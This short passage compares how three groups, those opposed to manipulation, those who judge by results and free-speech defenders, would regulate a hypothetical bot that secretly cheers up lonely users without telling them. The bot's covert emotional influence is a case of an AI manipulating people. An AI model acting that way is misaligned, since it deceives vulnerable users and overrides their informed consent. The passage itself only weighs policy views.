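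The three groups disagree most about the bot that secretly cheers up lonely users. People who object to manipulation would require a label even if every user felt better without one. People who judge by results would first want a trial comparing labelled and unlabelled versions, and would accept the label if it only slightly reduced the comfort users got from the bot. Defenders of free speech would let the platform decide whether to ban the bot.
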